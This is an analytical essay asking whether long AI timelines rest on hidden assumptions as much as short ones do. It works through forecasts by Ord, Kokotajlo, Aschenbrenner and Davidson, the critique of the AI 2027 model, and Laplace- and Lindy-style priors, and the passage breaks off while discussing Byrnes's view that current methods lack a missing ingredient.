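# Do long AI timelines rest on hidden assumptions as much as short ones do?

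## The criticism, the reply, and what counts as a smuggled assumption

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches some milestone. The two most common milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Forecasters set the exact threshold for transformative AI differently. Timelines matter because people use them to plan. For example, a research programme that needs eight years to produce results is a sensible bet if the milestone is thirty years away, but not if it is four.

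Forecasters with short timelines put most of their probability on transformative AI arriving within about ten years, those with long timelines put most of it decades away, and those with broad timelines spread it over both periods. Critics say the case for a substantial chance of transformative AI within a decade looks like an admission of ignorance but assumes premises that favour early dates. Defenders answer that long forecasts contain premises of the same kind. To judge between them, we need to know how smuggling an assumption into a forecast differs from simply making one.

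### Short, long and broad timelines

*Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses Dario Amodei as its example of short timelines and Ege Erdil as its example of long ones. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work.

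The meanings of "short" and "long" have changed over time. Ord relays the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" meant ten to twenty years, and "long" meant there was no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years, or perhaps even this century. Erdil's 2045 would have been near the upper limit of the old "short". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a current discussion that ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates held mostly by people who expect the present approach to AI to fail.

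Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines rather than join either camp. Ord's own are very broad, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. These estimates are for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Ord puts the chance of such AI arriving within the next five years at about one in five.

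Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for short timelines, has a broad distribution. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have come by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, the distribution has 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Kokotajlo's timelines are short by the usual definition, since about three quarters of the probability falls before 2037, but they are also broad, and summarizing them as "2030" leaves out most of the forecast.

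### The argument from uncertainty

The argument for broad timelines has three premises. Nobody has evidence that fixes the date of transformative AI. A person without such evidence should spread belief over all the dates that remain credible. The next ten years are among those dates. The conclusion is that the next ten years should receive a substantial share of the probability.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises give the coming decade some probability but do not specify how much. A modest version of the argument needs only a small probability, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe may justify precautions. The version in dispute needs much more than 1%, so it needs a rule for spreading probability over a range. That rule must specify how far into the future the range extends, what quantity it covers, and whether every part of it gets equal weight.

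Ord does supply a rule, based on expert disagreement rather than pure ignorance. Ord argues that informed people with different backgrounds still disagree, and that anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must assume their peers almost never see the question more clearly than they do. Many of those experts also hold broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their distributions overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

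This is reasonable, but a mixture of forecasts keeps any assumptions behind the individual forecasts. It also needs weights, which humility alone can't determine. Suppose one group of experts gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and another gives it 10%. Equal weights yield 35%, but giving the sceptical group four times the weight of the other yields 20%.

### The criticism

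Spreading belief over a wider range of dates can favour early ones, partly because of arithmetic. Timelines cannot begin before the present but have a long tail into the future, and forecasters often draw them as something like a lognormal curve, a bell shape with its right side stretched out. If such a curve has a median of 12 years and an 80% interval from 6 to 24 years, it gives about a 5% chance within five years. Widening the interval to between 3 and 48 years, with the same median, raises that chance to about 21%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI and has only expressed more doubt.

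For someone whose median is three years, though, the same widening cuts the chance of arrival within five years from about 83% to 68%. With this kind of curve and a fixed median, greater width always moves the probability of arrival by a given date towards 50%. The median can also change. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett proposed corrections to Cotra's forecast, which estimated the computation that transformative AI would need, and found that they made the forecast both more uncertain and later. The charge that breadth favours early dates is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is fair against a forecaster who attributes the added near-term probability to uncertainty alone and never explains why the median did not change.

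Critics have mostly made this charge against particular arguments. One frequent target is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found "several load-bearing leaps of faith" in that argument. According to the analysis, the obstacles may be solvable, but solving them would take new tools and more time. The analysis also argued that policymakers assessing the argument need to know which assumptions it makes and how likely those are to hold.

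Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a more general version of the criticism in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski. Benson-Tilsen reconstructs the usual case for AGI soon as an argument from the growing list of tasks that AI systems can perform. Current systems may still do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks, but because the list keeps growing, current research programmes will soon produce systems that succeed on those too. Benson-Tilsen calls this an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise, and offers several candidates for the premise. It might be that the trend has already been moving towards more creative tasks and will continue, that AI need not be creative itself so long as it helps human researchers build something that is, or that current systems are already creative. Benson-Tilsen reports that people who are confident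 of AGI soon have mostly failed to say which of these they believe, or what justifies the induction.

Demski, who Benson-Tilsen reports gives roughly even odds of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, tried to fill the gap. Demski first argued that language models had gone from roughly elementary-school writing in 2018 to graduate-school level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped there. Benson-Tilsen objected that these models learn mainly from text that humans wrote, so stopping within the human range would not be a coincidence. Demski conceded that this defeated the extrapolation as stated, and argued instead that AI companies could again raise the limit that human-written text imposes. They had already done so twice in about four years by substantially changing their training methods, once to learn from human ratings and once to learn from problems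 with checkable answers.

That exchange shows what the criticism can achieve. It replaced an unexamined premise with one that people can check against the record of AI research, though it did not refute short timelines. But Benson-Tilsen is criticizing confidence that AGI is near, and a forecaster with broad timelines makes a weaker claim. A critic of broad timelines has to show that the spread itself contains the early date.

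### A toy example

Suppose Anna has no idea how much more computing AGI will need. Forecasters often measure this in factors of ten of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Anna spreads her belief evenly over the next twelve factors of ten and expects the industry to cross one a year. In ten years it will cross ten of the twelve, so she puts the chance of AGI within the decade at 10/12, or 83%.

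Ben has no idea when AGI will come either, and he spreads his probability evenly over the next hundred years. That gives a 10/100, or 10%, chance that it comes in the next ten years. Anna and Ben can both say that their estimates express ignorance.

If computing grows by a steady factor of ten a year, Anna's and Ben's units are interchangeable, so the units alone can't explain the gap between their forecasts. Anna's twelve factors of ten are twelve years, so Anna's "ignorance" is certainty that AGI will arrive within twelve years, which is not an open-minded position. Ben's position looks just as odd in Anna's units. A hundred years at that pace is a hundred factors of ten, so Ben gives serious weight to the idea that AGI needs more than 10<sup>80</sup> times today's computing, and 10<sup>80</sup> is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ben can reply that growth in computing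 will slow down, or that computing is not what AI lacks. Either may be true, but each is a claim about the world that Ben didn't state when spreading the probability evenly over a century.

The choice of unit makes a certain range feel natural. Twelve factors of ten, a trillionfold increase, sounds like a generous allowance for the unknown, and so does a hundred years.

The general rule is that if belief runs evenly over N factors of ten, and the industry crosses k of them in a decade, the chance within that decade is k/N. Small changes to either number matter a great deal:

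| Even spread over | Pace | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 factors of ten | 1 a year | 83% |
| 12 factors of ten | 0.6 a year (fourfold annual growth) | 50% |
| 24 factors of ten | 1 a year | 42% |
| 12 factors of ten | 1 to 1.5 a decade | 8% to 13% |
| 50 years | – | 20% |
| 100 years | – | 10% |
| 1,000 years | – | 1% |

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, in Situational Awareness, contains a closely similar example. Aschenbrenner once thought it unreasonable to concentrate so much probability on this decade, since uncertainty about AGI should spread the probability over many years. Aschenbrenner reversed that view after deciding that the uncertainty should be over factors of ten in effective compute rather than over years. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 factors of ten a decade at its best. Aschenbrenner expects about five in four years and more than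 ten this decade, followed by much slower progress, because spending on computing will approach the most the economy can support and chip designers will have used up the one-time gains from specialising their hardware for AI.

With those inputs, an even spread over factors of ten does put the most likely single year for AGI in this decade, however many factors the spread covers, because the probability per year rises and falls with the pace. Aschenbrenner claims little more than that here, and allows that reasonable people may disagree about the median. But the decade's total probability also depends on how many factors the range should contain, which an argument about pace cannot settle. If the decade covers ten factors, its total is 83% for a range of twelve and 25% for a range of forty.

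Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, reasons along similar lines in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He calls these probability distributions "super wide" but still concludes that AGI comes "either this decade or bust", which he immediately softens to a lower chance per year afterwards. His reason is that training computation has grown more than fourfold a year and cannot keep doing so past 2030. Wide uncertainty is consistent with a higher probability of AGI in the near future, but in Patel's forecast that higher probability comes from the claim about computation, not from the uncertainty.

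### What makes an assumption smuggled

A smuggled assumption is a premise that strongly influences a forecast but is either unstated or undefended. Every forecast needs premises, so relying on one is not in itself smuggling. Three other things are also easy to confuse with smuggling.

One kind of assumption is a declared modelling choice. Tom Davidson's framework for the foundation Open Philanthropy treats the history of AI as a run of failed trials and calculates the chance that the next trial succeeds. A trial can be a year, a researcher-year or a quantity of computation. Davidson names these options and warns that different people using the framework would get different results, so readers know he has made a choice even if they dislike it. Aschenbrenner also openly switches from years to factors of ten and gives his reasons.

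An estimate backed by evidence is a separate case. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans, and found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Projecting that figure forward may be a mistake, but the figure itself comes from measurement.

Finally, definitions can move a date by decades, even though they can't be true or false. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best AI of the day already counted as AGI, while his own median for transformative AI is 2038. People who use different definitions aren't smuggling in an assumption as long as they say which milestone they mean. But a forecaster who uses evidence about one milestone to predict the date of another, without explaining the step between them, is relying on an unstated premise.

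Three questions help to sort the cases, and they apply to long forecasts as much as to short ones. Is the assumption disclosed where an ordinary reader of the forecast would see it? How far does the forecast date move when the assumption changes within a credible range? What evidence supports it? Failing to disclose a premise is a minor lapse if the premise barely affects the date, but a premise that moves the date by twenty years on no evidence is a serious weakness even when it is disclosed.

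The tests can be applied to the computer model behind *AI 2027*, which fits the charge that a wide spread can conceal an early date better than any of the arguments above. titotal (2025) examined its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model's milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a human. Its time-horizon method starts with METR's measure of task length at an 80% success rate, which is 15 minutes in 2025, and projects it forward. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to a branch in which every further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

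Those shrinking intervals (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on) form a geometric series that adds up to 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months. At that point the projected task length becomes infinite. As titotal points out, the date when this happens depends on neither the starting length nor the target. Even if the starting length were a nanosecond and the target a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar on the full simulation, cutting the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035, so the change did affect the other branches.

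The model does passably on disclosure: the 10% rule was described in words, but without an equation that would have alerted readers to the infinity. The results are also highly sensitive to the rule. Changing 10% to 5% moves the infinity from 45 months to 90, and changing it to 20% moves it to under two years. Yet the original version held the 10% fixed while drawing other quantities at random from wide ranges. Readers could easily have taken the whole width of the resulting broad curve, including its early part, as a measure of how little anyone knows.

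The rule does worst on support. One argument for it was that the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller for humans than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. Another was that METR's doubling time had fallen to 3.5 months in 2024–2025. titotal replied that the comparison with humans may not carry over to AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from, and that many other curves also fit a recent speed-up based on a few data points. A third argument, from the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, if anything supported the opposite conclusion. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, agreed to remove it, and a later version of the model adds uncertainty to the 10%. An early date is still possible, but on this branch it came much more from the choice of curve than from the measured position of AI in 2025.

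Defenders of short timelines seldom deny that such cases exist. Their answer, the parity reply, is that long forecasts rest on hidden assumptions just as short ones do. Their three examples are the assumptions that progress can be measured in calendar years, regardless of the effort or computing power used in those years; that current methods lack some ingredient that will take a long time to find; and that there will be another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest like those that followed earlier disappointments.

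## Counting progress in calendar years

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before considering a given body of evidence. A calendar-time prior gives every year an equal chance of producing AGI, however much AI research is done that year. It treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, like 2025, when some of the world's largest companies did. Defenders of short timelines complain that this prior makes AGI look distant before anyone has examined the evidence. Ben used a crude form of it when he spread his probability evenly over the next hundred years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy uses a much more careful version, with arithmetic simple enough to redo by hand, and it supports the complaint less than one might expect.

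### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and took the fraction of successes. After ten sunrises in ten days, that gives 11/12. The rule follows from assuming that each day has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

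To apply the rule to AGI, we can treat each year as a trial that succeeds if somebody builds AGI. AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021, and the chance shrinks slightly with each further failure. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and a 50% chance by the end of 2085.

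In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson starts from this calculation but rejects it as too optimistic. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. Other attempts to turn ignorance into equal probabilities run into similar paradoxes.

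People often use a casual version of the rule and assume that something that has lasted X years will probably last about X more. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. Nobody would guess that it has about a month left, because we know how long buildings usually last. Similarly, people knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's rule doesn't account for that knowledge.

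### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had received only an annual note with the number of AI researchers, the amount of computing they use, and the news that nobody has built AGI yet. The note leaves out what AI systems can do. For Davidson, AGI must also cost no more than a human doing the same work.

The forecaster has to make four choices. The first-trial probability is the chance of success at the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at 50%. The start date determines which failures count. The definition of a trial sets the unit for counting attempts. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 attempts fail. The chance for the next attempt falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with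 a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks values between a half and one give sensible updates, and mostly uses one.

With one virtual success, the whole forecast reduces to a short formula. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. This is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the record shows one success in N + n trials, so the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n) and fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying the failure probabilities for the next m trials cancels all but the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore

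m / (N − 1 + n + m).

Laplace's rule has N = 2, so with n = 64 and m = 16 the formula gives 16/81, the same 20% as before. Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, so N = 300 and the formula gives 16/379, or 4%.

The formula also shows what a first-trial probability means in years. There is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so choosing 1/300 amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI had even odds of arriving by 2255. Every row below counts in calendar years from 1956:

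| First-trial probability | Even odds by, as seen in 1956 | Chance by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 2005 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 4955 | 0.5% |

The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 varies about fortyfold even when progress is always counted in calendar years. A calendar-time prior therefore gives long timelines only when the forecaster also believes that AGI was very hard from the outset.

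The table also weakens a common argument for long timelines, that people have tried for decades and failed. At 1/1,000, the chance by 2036 would be 1.6% if research had begun in 2021, so 64 years of failure lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Davidson concludes that failure so far can't justify a figure below about 5%. In this framework, a lower figure comes from what someone assumed before counting any failures.

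### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to find a base rate. The one he trusts most is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would imply about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the goals it includes, so Davidson treats a first-trial probability of 1/50 as optimistic, 1/300 as conservative and 1/3,000 as a floor.

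Another class is technology that transforms work and society. Davidson counts two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and derives a ceiling of 1/130. This is far higher than two events in ten thousand years would suggest, because he assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress. He derives another ceiling, 1/100, by applying the same reasoning to every transformative technology that scientists are now trying to build. A higher number would imply more breakthroughs than anyone expects. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have historically resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. This class has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least relevant.

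Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and says reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, treats the reference classes and the upward adjustments for other units as the most important part of the framework. Judged by the tests for a smuggled assumption, Davidson discloses the 1/300 figure clearly, but the forecast is highly sensitive to it and the evidence for it is thin.

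### What changes when the unit changes

Davidson repeats the exercise with two other units: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. His estimates for AGI by 2036, as of 2021, were:

| Unit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
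| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central combined figure starts with 30% weight on each unit and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from any rule that implied AGI was likely by 2020. The low figure gives compute no weight. Even the central figure implies a long timeline, with a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

The central estimate is nearly four times as high with compute as with calendar years. The formula shows that the two estimates aren't directly comparable, so the difference supports the complaint about calendar years less strongly than it seems to.

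To count trials by growth in researchers, Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at an ordinary pace gets the same forecast as it does from the calendar count. His ordinary pace is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014. He estimates growth in AI research at about 11%, based on the number of published papers, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 past failures become 160 and the 16 coming trials become 40. The formula then gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The chance rises by less than two and a half times because faster growth also increases the number of past failures.

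Converting compute into years also requires assuming how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of total research. Davidson prefers five, based on an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. An ordinary field takes about 16.5 years to double its total research, so at five to one, each doubling of compute counts as 3.3 years of research in an ordinary field.

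Davidson starts the count from what one dollar of computing would buy in 1956 and ends it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Since the price of computation fell by 11 factors of ten in between, this comes to about 59 doublings. For the years to 2036 he assumes a further hundredfold fall in price and considers two levels of spending on the largest training run. In ordinary research years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 throughout, the counts are:

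| Unit | Failures to 2020 | Trials, 2021–2036 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 160 | 40 | 8% |
| Compute, $100 million run | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Compute, $100 billion run | 193 | 69 | 12% |

On this basis, compute gives a probability of a little under 10% when Davidson averages the two spending levels. He raises this to 15% by adding models based on biology, which compare the compute needed for AGI with the computation in a human upbringing or in the whole of evolution. Most of the increase comes from a later start date. In half of the weighted models, the count begins only when a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in about two weeks, so it excludes decades of earlier failure.

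Davidson discloses this, but in a footnote to the summary table. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasts papers that state all their assumptions in the opening pages with those whose "key assumptions are scattered throughout". Scattering assumptions can lead readers to mistakes such as attributing the rise from 4% to 15% to the change of unit.

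The result also depends on how many doublings of compute count as one doubling of research. If it takes ten, the $100 million case gives 4.4%, almost the same as counting calendar years. If it takes only one, the two spending cases give 13% and 22%. Under that extreme assumption, rapid growth in compute can raise the probability substantially even when the initial estimate is sceptical. With a first-trial probability of 1/3,000 and a $100 billion run, the chance is 8%, compared with 0.5% when counting calendar years.

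With Davidson's preferred exchange rate, though, changing the unit multiplies the forecast by two or three, while raising the first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the ends of his preferred range, multiplies it by six. Defenders of short timelines who want to explain why this forecast is long therefore have more reason to examine the first-trial probability of 1/300 than the use of calendar years.

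### Lindy's rule and the choice of start date

Lindy's rule is a rule of thumb for predicting how much longer something will last when only its age is known. If it has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *a*/(*a* + *t*). It therefore has even odds of doubling its age, and a one-in-four chance of ending before its age has grown by a third. This is Laplace's rule with time divided into many very short trials. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of *m* further failures after *n* failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*), and the ones make almost no difference when *n* is large.

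Lindy's rule gives a 25% chance that something will end within a third of its current age. AI research will be 70 years old at the end of 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an end within about 23 years, or by about 2050. Some people prefer to count from 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The age is then nine years, and the rule gives a 25% chance of an end within three years.

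The two counts estimate the end of different things. The count from 1956 measures how long people have looked for AGI without building it. That search could end because they succeed or because they give up, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. The count from 2017 measures how long one design has dominated the field. A better design could replace the transformer while AGI was still far away, or AGI could arrive while transformers were still dominant. So a 25% chance that the transformer era ends within three years is not a 25% chance of AGI within three years, unless something ties the two events together. People also disagree about whether AGI needs a new paradigm at all, which is a separate question.

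Someone could reply that 2017 is simply the right start date in Davidson's sense, because failures with older and hopeless methods say little about the methods in use now. This is a reasonable view, and it does make the count one of attempts at AGI. But then Lindy's rule also brings in Laplace's 50% first-trial probability, as if AGI had been an even bet in the transformer's first year. With 1/300 in its place, the start date hardly matters:

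| Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's rule | 13% | 53% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |

The start date determines how many failures to count, and failures change a forecast much only if the forecaster expected success. Davidson finds the same pattern with a start in 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain's. Starting then raises his estimate for 2036 from 12% to 19% with a first-trial probability of 1/50, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% with 1/300.

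He also considers the objection that people have tried to automate their work since antiquity. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. This is the clearest case in the report of calendar counting producing a long forecast on its own, and it treats a year of the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Davidson corrects for this by weighting the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 trials, and the chance is between 1% and 7%.

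### What would justify one unit over another

A unit suits this kind of forecast if equal amounts of it carry equal chances of success. Years plainly fail that test if a field's effort changes a lot. Davidson's case for researcher-years comes from a standard economic model of research, in which technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δLA<sup>φ</sup>.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Past progress makes further progress easier if the exponent φ is above zero, and harder if it is below zero. As long as φ is less than 1, the level of technology is proportional to total past research raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). A 1% increase in total research then always improves the technology by the same percentage, about 2% if φ is 0.5. If each 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, then so does each 1% increase in total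 research, which Davidson counts as one trial.

There is fairly good evidence that φ is below 1. The number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century, but the growth of technology did not accelerate to match. The premise about equal chances is a judgement, which Davidson defends by arguing that nobody knows, even to within several factors of ten, how much research AGI needs. His argument for compute has the same form, but uses growth in the largest training run instead of growth in the number of researchers. It rests on the view, common among AI researchers, that bigger training runs drive progress.

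The seemingly simpler assumption that every researcher-year has an equal chance of producing AGI leads to strange forecasts in a field that grows exponentially. Probability is concentrated around one period, so AGI might look much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. And after a thousand years of growing but unsuccessful effort, the forecaster would be as hopeful about the next year as ever.

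Davidson's percentage units weaken the complaint about calendar years. If research or compute grows by a steady percentage, every year contains the same number of trials, so calendar years are a good unit. Anna's factors of ten and Ben's years were interchangeable for the same reason. A critic of calendar years therefore has to show more than that AI has more researchers and computing than it used to. The critic has to show that these inputs are growing faster than they do in an ordinary field, or faster than they did in AI's past.

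How growth in compute compares with the past depends on the period. Davidson's figures imply that compute grew by an average of about 0.28 factors of ten a year between 1956 and 2020. Up to 2036, growth would be slower than that in his $100 million case, at about 0.21 a year, and faster in his $100 billion case, at 0.40. The fourfold annual growth that Dwarkesh Patel cites is 0.6 factors of ten a year, more than double the historical average. If that pace holds, calendar years are a bad measure of how much effort the field is making.

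Some people reject the whole idea of trials. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one whose probability bears on all later trials, and called the resulting prior "useless". AGI research is indeed not a series of separate yearly draws, because research accumulates. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, but a model that gives AGI the same chance each year, provided it hasn't already arrived, makes the first year the most likely arrival date.

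Davidson tests how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty. He holds the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed and finds that the calendar-year figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Success in the early years becomes unlikely under this assumption, so more of the probability falls later. But the model doesn't specify how many achievements remain. Someone who knows that three independent ones are still missing after 64 years of trying gets a chance of only 0.8%, even starting from Laplace's generous 50% for each. Information about what is missing can therefore shift the forecast more than the choice of unit does, and Davidson's isolated forecaster lacks that information.

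### When growth slows

The usual objection to measuring progress by compute or researchers is that neither can keep growing at recent rates. Patel and Aschenbrenner both accept this for compute. At Davidson's exchange rate, fourfold annual growth in compute is equivalent to 6.6 ordinary research years per calendar year. If spending levelled off and the price of computation halved every two and a half years, as Davidson assumes for the period after 2036, the figure would drop to 1.3. A forecast based on compute would then advance at nearly the same pace as one based on calendar years.

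The number of researchers also has a limit, since at 11% growth a year they would eventually outnumber the human population. Once the number stops growing, each further 1% increase in total research takes longer than the one before. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows until about 2100 and then stays constant. The researcher-based count makes AGI more likely in the next decade than the calendar count does, but it also gives a much higher chance of a very long wait. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it leaves a 30% to 46% chance that AGI takes more than 80,000 years of effort, depending on how fast the field grows before it levels off, compared with 0.4% for the calendar count.

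### The forecast since 2021

Davidson's 8% is what his isolated forecaster should have believed at the start of 2021, and was not meant to take all the evidence into account. He noted at the time that anyone able to rule out AGI by 2025 should lower the figure for 2036 to 4.6%. By his definition, AGI did not arrive by then. By the end of 2026, the probability from the simple calendar count falls further, to 10/379, or 2.6%.

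That number fell during a period of rapid progress, including the growth in task length that METR measured. The model counts each of those years as another failure, just like a year in the 1970s. Davidson designed it that way to establish a starting point before looking at AI itself. Using it as a finished forecast today would ignore most of the evidence that people now argue about.

Some of the compute assumptions also look too low now. If training compute has grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, it passed the level Davidson assumed for 2036 in his $100 million case during 2026. It would pass the 2036 level in his central case, a $1 billion run, in 2027.

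With that growth in the formula, the number of failed trials rises to about 233 by the end of 2026. This keeps the first-trial probability at 1/300 and the ratio at five doublings of compute to one of research. If fourfold growth then continues until 2036, the next ten years contain 66 trials and the chance of AGI is 11%. If it lasts only until 2030 and compute then grows only through falling prices, there are 34 trials and the chance is 6%. Both are well above the calendar count's 2.6%, so counting in years does lengthen the forecast in this period.

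But both figures are far too low for a short timeline. Raising the first-trial probability wouldn't raise them enough, because even a forecaster who began in 1956 almost certain of immediate success would now have seen 233 failures, and would get at most 66/299, or 22%. To reach even odds by 2036, they would need a later start date or evidence about what AI systems can already do.

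## The presumption that an ingredient is missing

Information about what AI still lacks can shift a forecast more than the choice of unit does. Many people with long timelines believe they have such information. They think current methods lack an idea that AGI needs, and that finding it will take a long time.

When people say that AI needs a new paradigm, they may mean that current methods lack an idea, that researchers will struggle to find it, or that companies will need years to turn it into a working system. A long timeline depends on the first claim and at least one of the other two. The best-known critics of language models agree that an idea is missing, but they disagree widely about how long it will take to find and develop.

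### What language models might lack

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever companies add to them. He points to the human cortex as proof that a better method exists. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated many times, that starts with random settings. It must be fairly simple, because only about 25,000 genes specify the brain and the rest of the body. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets.

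Language models get most of their power from imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go beyond it. Children can do without imitation when they have to. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language when they had none to copy.

Byrnes is much less certain about when someone will find the brain's algorithm, and in 2025 he guessed 5 to 25 years. But he thinks that once that algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about two years and 30 person-years of research. He also thinks training it might take no more computing power than a gaming graphics card provides.

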